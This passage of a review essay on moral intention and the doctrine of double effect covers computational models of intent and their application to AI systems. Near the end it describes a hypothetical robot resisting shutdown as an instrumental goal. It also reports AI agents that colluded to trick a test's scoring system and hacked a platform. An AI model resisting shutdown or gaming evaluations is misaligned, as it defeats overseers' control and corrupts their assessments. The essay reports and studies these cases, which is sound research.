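In *Moral Dimensions*, Scanlon (2008) calls the appeal of double effect "illusory" and explains it by distinguishing two uses of moral principles. People use them to decide what to do and, afterwards, to assess how someone made a decision. Intention matters to the second use, and it is easy to mistake a flaw in the agent's reasoning for a reason against the act. When a doctor kills a patient to provide organs for five others, Scanlon says the act is wrong because saving five people does not justify an exception to the prohibition on killing, not because of the doctor's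 intention.

The equipment study comes close to testing whether ordinary people agree. Suppose the trolley is heading for five people and the equipment, and Hank diverts it towards one person only to protect the equipment. Under the 2018 rule, the act's permissibility is zero, even though five people live, because he had no intention to help. Scanlon's view implies that the act is as permissible as it would be for anyone else. Participants generally judged acts somewhat less permissible when the equipment was involved, but Kleiman-Weiner describes the effects as "quite subtle". The clearest effect came when Hank let five people die and thereby saved the equipment, which is not a case of doing the right thing for the wrong reason. When he did the right thing, participants usually assumed that his motive was good, so the study could show little about how they would judge a bad one.

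Levine and colleagues' story with a stated bad aim is a better test. When participants read that the agent threw the switch in order to kill the one person, the share who found this permissible fell from 72% to 49%. The drop is large enough to show that intention affects people's judgments. Some of those who still accepted the act did not believe the stated motive. Applying the 2015 rule separately to participants who thought the agent acted to save people and those who thought he acted to kill gives an overall prediction of 39%, which is compatible with the observed 49% in a group of only 55.

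The result doesn't refute Scanlon, because his claim is about what is permissible, and he expects people to confuse judgments of acts with judgments of agents. Some participants may have answered "no" because they thought the agent was a bad person. The models predict such answers whether or not the participants were confused.

### Harm as a means, and rival models

Neither rule fits the loop track well if hitting the man counts as intended harm. With p equal to 1, the 2015 rule gives a permissibility of 0.16 and the 2018 rule gives 0. Yet 56% of Hauser and colleagues' respondents accepted the equivalent act, as did an average of 72% across the 42 countries in Awad and colleagues' study. One could reply that being hit is a lesser harm than being killed, but neither rule has a term for how bad the intended harm is. The mismatch may also arise because the researchers estimated the importance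 of intention from cases of suspected malice, and people may object much more to someone who wants a death than to someone who reluctantly uses a person to save others.

*The Means/Side-Effect Distinction in Moral Cognition* (Feltz and May, 2017) combined 101 studies with 24,058 participants and found that people judged harm as a means slightly worse than harm as a side effect. Most of the difference depended on personal contact, such as pushing the victim. In studies where different people rated each kind of case on a scale, the average difference was 0.99 standard deviations with contact and 0.41 without it. In yes-or-no studies without contact, the effect was roughly equivalent to a drop in approval from 72% to 54%. Approval in the loop track case ranged from 48% to 89% across four studies, two of which found no difference from a matched case where hitting the man was a side effect.

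The pattern also appears outside trolley problems. In *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) used a language model to write everyday dilemmas from causal diagrams. In one, an architect's renovation of a park temporarily deprives residents of it. One hundred people judged harm as a means less permissible and more intended than harm as a side effect. Whether the harm would have happened anyway affected permissibility more than twice as much as this distinction did. People also judged unavoidable harm less intended, as the counterfactual test would suggest. Unlike Kleiman-Weiner's participants, they did not judge harmful actions more harshly than failures to prevent harm.

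Other researchers have questioned how the model counts lives. Engelmann and Waldmann, in *Moral Reasoning with Multiple Effects*, found that judgments of whether an act is justified depend on the ratio of people helped to people harmed. The 2015 model's lives score uses the difference between these numbers, so it is the same for saving five by killing one as for saving 100 by killing 96. The model's noisy valuations make its intention score sensitive to the ratio, which partly compensates. The full rule gives 0.81 for the first case and 0.71 for the second.

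A more radical alternative leaves out intentions. *Why moral judgments change across variations of trolley-like problems* presents a model in which people compare the values of the options and may also have a bias towards one response. Across three experiments, changes in that bias accounted for how people's choices differed between versions of the problem. The model also predicts response times, which Kleiman-Weiner's does not. But it does not explain why the bias changes between versions, or predict what people think the agent intended.

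Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum also worked with Sosa, Ullman and colleagues on *Moral Dynamics*, which keeps the inference of mental states but uses it differently. The paper models judgments of animated scenes in which one figure pushes another into a fireball. In the model, the observer infers how much the agent wanted to cause harm from the physical effort the agent put into it, and condemns the agent in proportion. Throwing a switch does not provide this graded evidence of desire, because it takes the same effort whether the agent wants to murder or rescue someone.

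In *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making*, Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg combined an inferred intention with the probability that the outcome would have been different if the agent had not been there. In their animations, a blue figure moves boxes while a red one tries to reach a star in time. Participants held a blue figure that blocked the way on purpose more responsible if the red one would otherwise have succeeded. In all three experiments, the combined model fitted judgments of responsibility better than intention or causal role alone. Responsibility differs from permissibility, and people can judge it only once they know the outcome.

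## What did later work correct, and can the test be applied to AI systems?

Later researchers kept the idea that agents intend the outcomes their choices depend on. They stated the test for this more precisely, added a category for side effects that the law treats as intended, and looked for ways to apply the test to systems whose beliefs and values nobody can see.

### Intention in a causal model

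In 2018, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner replaced influence diagrams with causal models, which describe a situation using variables and equations that link them. In the side-track case, one variable records whether the agent throws the switch. Two equations specify that the five people die if the agent does not throw it and that the man on the side track dies if the agent does. The agent assigns a utility to every complete description of what might happen and a probability to each way the world might work.

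Suppose the agent chooses action *a*. A set of variables passes the test if some alternative action *b* satisfies:

EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*b*, with each variable in the set held at the value *a* would give it)

A set of outcomes passes the test if *b* would be at least as good as *a* were those outcomes going to happen anyway. The agent intends to affect a variable if that variable belongs to a set that passes the test and contains no smaller set that passes.

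This version specifies that a "removed" outcome keeps the value that the agent's action would have given it. The alternative also only needs to be as good as the chosen action, not better, so the loop track result no longer depends on a small penalty for throwing the switch.

Like the 2015 definition, this one tests sets of outcomes, because an agent may have more than one sufficient reason to act. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's example, Louis plants a bomb where Rufus and Sibella are about to have lunch, and would do so to kill either one alone. If only one of them were certain to die anyway, he would still plant it to kill the other. If both were, he would have no reason to plant it, so under this definition he intends both deaths.

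The result also depends on which alternatives the test considers. Daniel, a philanthropist, can fund a programme that supports 5 schools and 4 clinics or one that supports 2 schools and 5 clinics. Each school or clinic supported adds 1 to his utility, and running either programme subtracts 1. He chooses the first. The table shows the utility of each option as described and when some of the first programme's results would happen whatever he does.

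| What is certain anyway | 5 schools, 4 clinics | 2 schools, 5 clinics | Do nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| 5 schools | 8 | 9 | 5 |
| 4 clinics | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| 5 schools and 4 clinics | 8 | 8 | 9 |

If the test includes every alternative, the schools pass on their own, because Daniel would switch to the other programme if 5 schools were certain whatever he did. The clinics do not pass on their own, and the pair is not minimal because the schools alone pass. The test then implies, absurdly, that he intends to support schools but not clinics. If the only alternative is doing nothing, neither result passes alone but the two together do, so the test implies that he intends both.

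Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore let whoever applies the definition choose the alternatives. Doing nothing is often the natural choice, but not always. In another example, an agent saves George when they could have saved both Tom and Jim but ruined a new pair of shoes. If the only alternative is doing nothing, the agent intends just to save George. If the alternatives include saving Tom and Jim, which the paper calls the "moral" action, the agent also intends to protect the shoes. An observer may therefore need to judge what the agent should have done to work out what the agent intended. That is awkward for a theory in which judgments of permissibility depend on judgments of intention.

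An agent can intend to affect a variable without intending the particular result that follows. A surgeon who performs a dangerous cancer operation intends to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the patient's death even if the operation causes it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also require the intended result to have the highest expected utility among those the agent considers possible. Moving the zero point of utility does not change which result ranks highest, so this requirement avoids the flaw in the 2015 formula for the best foreseen outcome. However, it introduces another flaw, identified in 2024.

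### Side effects that the law counts as intended

Ashton applies both the 2015 and the 2018 definitions to a case from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales. A plane's owner puts a bomb on board to collect the insurance money, knowing that the explosion will kill everyone on the plane but not wanting them dead. The owner would not plant the bomb if the insurer were going to pay anyway, so the owner intends to get the money. But the owner would plant it whether or not it affected the passengers' survival, so their deaths are a side effect under both definitions.

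English law can nevertheless treat these deaths as murder. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, explains that under *R v Woollin* a jury may infer intention if death or serious injury was a virtually certain result of the defendant's actions and the defendant knew this. Lawyers call this oblique intent. The Model Penal Code, which many American states have adopted in part, has a similar category for people who act "knowingly".

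Ashton adds oblique intent to both definitions. An agent who intends one outcome obliquely intends a separate side effect if either of these probabilities is above a high threshold:

- the probability of the side effect, given the action
- the probability of the side effect, given that the intended outcome happens

The second probability matters if the bomb is unreliable. If it has a 1.5% chance of exploding, the passengers will probably survive, but they are certain to die if the owner's plan succeeds. If the test ignored the second probability, the owner could use the bomb's poor quality as a defence.

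Oblique intent stops people from escaping responsibility for a harm they foresaw just because it was not their aim. It is also easier to establish than direct intent because it requires knowing what the agent expected, but not a full account of what the agent valued. Ashton considers oblique intent important for algorithms because he thinks they are more likely to cause criminal harm as a side effect than as a goal.

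But oblique intent cannot replace the distinction between means and side effects in a theory of permissibility. The death of the man on the side track is virtually certain, so an agent who throws the switch to save five people obliquely intends it, which puts the rescuer in the same category as the bomber. Ashton recognises a similar problem with surgeons, who foresee harm to their patients, and notes that the law needs other doctrines to excuse them. Kleiman-Weiner's 2018 rule for permissibility already distinguishes the rescuer from the bomber by comparing the harm with the best alternative. Under that rule, the bombing would be impermissible because it causes needless deaths, even if those deaths don't count as intended.

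Everyday use of "intentionally" does not match oblique intent either. In a 2003 experiment by Joshua Knobe, a company chairman approves a plan knowing that it will affect the environment, which he does not care about. When the plan harmed the environment, 82% of people said the chairman did so intentionally, but when it helped, only 23% said the help was intentional. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that simulate human participants, includes this experiment and gives the original figures, from 78 people in a Manhattan park. Ashton's definition treats the harm and the help alike because it considers only how likely they were.

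### Intended means and instrumental goals

The flaw in the 2018 definition appears when luck can give an agent a better result than its own plan. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) imagine a system that recommends videos and earns a reward when the user keeps watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which earns the highest reward. The system cannot make this happen, yet the 2018 definition implies that it intends the user to "watch" only while asleep, because that is the best possible outcome for the system. It also implies that the system does not intend the watching it actually brings about.

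Ward and colleagues correct this by testing an outcome in particular circumstances. If users who are awake were certain to keep watching, any other choice of videos would be just as good for the system, so it intends them to watch. Making the same outcome certain for sleeping users would change nothing, because they leave the app running whatever it recommends, so the requirement of minimality excludes sleeping users. Ward and colleagues prove that, under their definition, an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if its decision is a cause of that outcome in its own model of the world.

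Their definition covers only direct intent, so it would still classify the deaths on the plane as a side effect. But it does count means as intended. A robot whose goal is to fetch coffee may need to get the beans, operate the espresso machine and prevent anyone from switching it off before it finishes. The robot intends each of these steps, because it could leave a step out of its plan if that step were certain to happen without its effort. AI safety researchers call such steps instrumental goals, which a system pursues because they help it achieve something else. Resisting shutdown is a means to the robot's goal, just as hitting the man is a means in the loop track case.

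The link to instrumental goals also has a mathematical form. An agent can intend an outcome only if a path of arrows in the influence diagram runs from the decision, through the outcome, to a utility. Tom Everitt and colleagues had already found the same condition for an "instrumental control incentive", which exists when an agent could benefit from controlling a variable. A designer can therefore rule out some intentions by inspecting the diagram. But a path does not prove intention. In the side-track case, a path runs from the switch, through the man's death, to the utility of −1, yet the agent does not intend to kill him.

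### Testing what a system intends

A definition based on beliefs and values is hard to apply to a system when nobody knows what it believes or values. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, express the doctrine in formal logic and use a program to check two trolley cases. Their method needs access to a system's intentions, so it cannot verify a black box.

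Ward and colleagues propose a behavioural test that avoids this requirement. The observer makes an outcome certain and sees whether the system changes its behaviour. If it does, the outcome was part of the reason for its original behaviour. They prove that this test agrees with their main definition if the system always finds the best policy when its situation changes, and changes policy only when it gains from the change.

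They first apply the test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to reach a coin. One AI agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the agent ignored the coin and kept running to the end, so getting the coin was not, on its own, the reason for its behaviour. Another agent, which had trained with coins in many places, changed course when the coin was in front of it, so by this test it did intend to get the coin. Both agents would have looked equally successful on the original levels.

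Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4, then a leading language model. They told it to make the user say "banana" once. When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. When the question already mentioned a banana, GPT-4 just agreed that it was a good choice. When the question mentioned an apple instead, GPT-4 still hinted, so naming a fruit was not enough to stop the hints. In another version, they told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 first steered the user towards "monkey" and, once the user had said it, moved on to "banana". Under the test, a system would behave this way if it intended "monkey" as a means to "banana".

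These exchanges from 2024 illustrate the method but do not measure how reliable it is. Language models can respond differently to small changes in wording, and the observer must decide which differences amount to a change of plan. Testing every combination of outcomes is also impractical, so the test can easily miss cases where a system has several sufficient reasons for acting.

One of the demonstrations gave a doubtful result. GPT-4 translated a passage containing dangerous information when a user asked it to, but refused when the user added that they already knew the information. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to give the user dangerous knowledge, because it refused when the user already had it.

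Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the passage was about until the user's extra sentence named the subject. In that case it did not intend to pass on the dangerous knowledge, just as Chisholm's Louis did not intend to kill his uncle by running over a pedestrian he did not recognise. Or GPT-4 may have understood the passage from the start, and the extra sentence made it put avoiding harm ahead of being helpful. In that case it may have intended to pass on the knowledge. The observer meant to change only whether the user already had the information, but the extra sentence may also have changed what GPT-4 believed or how it weighed its goals. The test is reliable only if the observer's causal model matches the system's own.

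Some AI systems may not have a causal model. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) considers agents that learn which actions earn rewards without learning to predict what those actions will lead to. It starts from the philosopher Antony Duff's legal definition, on which a person intends a result if they want it, believe that their action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. This definition doesn't explicitly require planning. The reward could stand in for the desire, and the learned tendency to repeat rewarded actions could stand in for the belief, though the paper concedes that this may stretch the word "belief" too far. Ashton's stricter view requires an agent to be able to predict the results of its actions with its own causal model.

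*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) applies Ward and colleagues' definition to the design of an algorithm instead. It treats an outcome as intentional if causing that outcome is the reason for the algorithm's structure. This test may reveal what the designers intended, but a trained system can pursue something else. For example, CoinRun's designers made collecting the coin the goal of the game, but one agent learned to run to the end of the level.

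What AI agents are trying to achieve already matters in practice. In August 2026, the evaluation group METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research investigated why OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents had worked together for days to trick a test's scoring system into accepting cheats.

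### AI systems as judges of human intentions

Whether an AI system can judge what people intend is a separate question from whether it has intentions of its own. Fränken and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4, Claude 2 and human participants the same questions about everyday dilemmas. Like people, both models rated harm as less permissible and more intended when it was a means to an end, and when the agent could have prevented it.

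The models' judgments of intention matched people's less closely than their judgments of permissibility did. Fränken and colleagues attribute this to how little the models' answers about intention varied, as they were often neutral or the lowest possible rating. The two models also agreed with each other less about intention (a correlation of 0.30) than about permissibility (0.63). GPT-4 had also written the dilemmas, but it could not reliably keep means and side effects apart when it generated both versions of a story together, so the researchers had to make it write them separately.

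More recent models can also agree with people about whether someone acted well while disagreeing about why they acted. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, compared five models with 867 people in two groups. The story was about a doctor who discovers fraudulent billing and either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. The models' average ratings of the doctor's character in these four situations correlated with the smaller group's at between 0.90 and 0.95. These correlations are weak evidence of agreement because they are based on only four averages.

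The models' ratings of motives clearly differed from people's. On a six-point scale, people in that group rated a doctor who reported the fraud as no more motivated by a wish to help others than one who stayed silent. All five models rated the doctor who reported it higher on this motive, by between 0.65 and 3.52 points. People also rated that doctor as more hostile towards colleagues, by 0.66 points, while the models' ratings showed small or inconsistent changes. In four of the five models, hostility ratings were also less closely related to character ratings than they were among people.

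In the 2015 model's terms, the AI systems resemble observers who assign a lower prior probability to bad motives. Wu and Dreher do not establish why. They asked about general motives, not whether a particular harm was a means or a side effect. The five AI systems, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were no longer among the strongest available.
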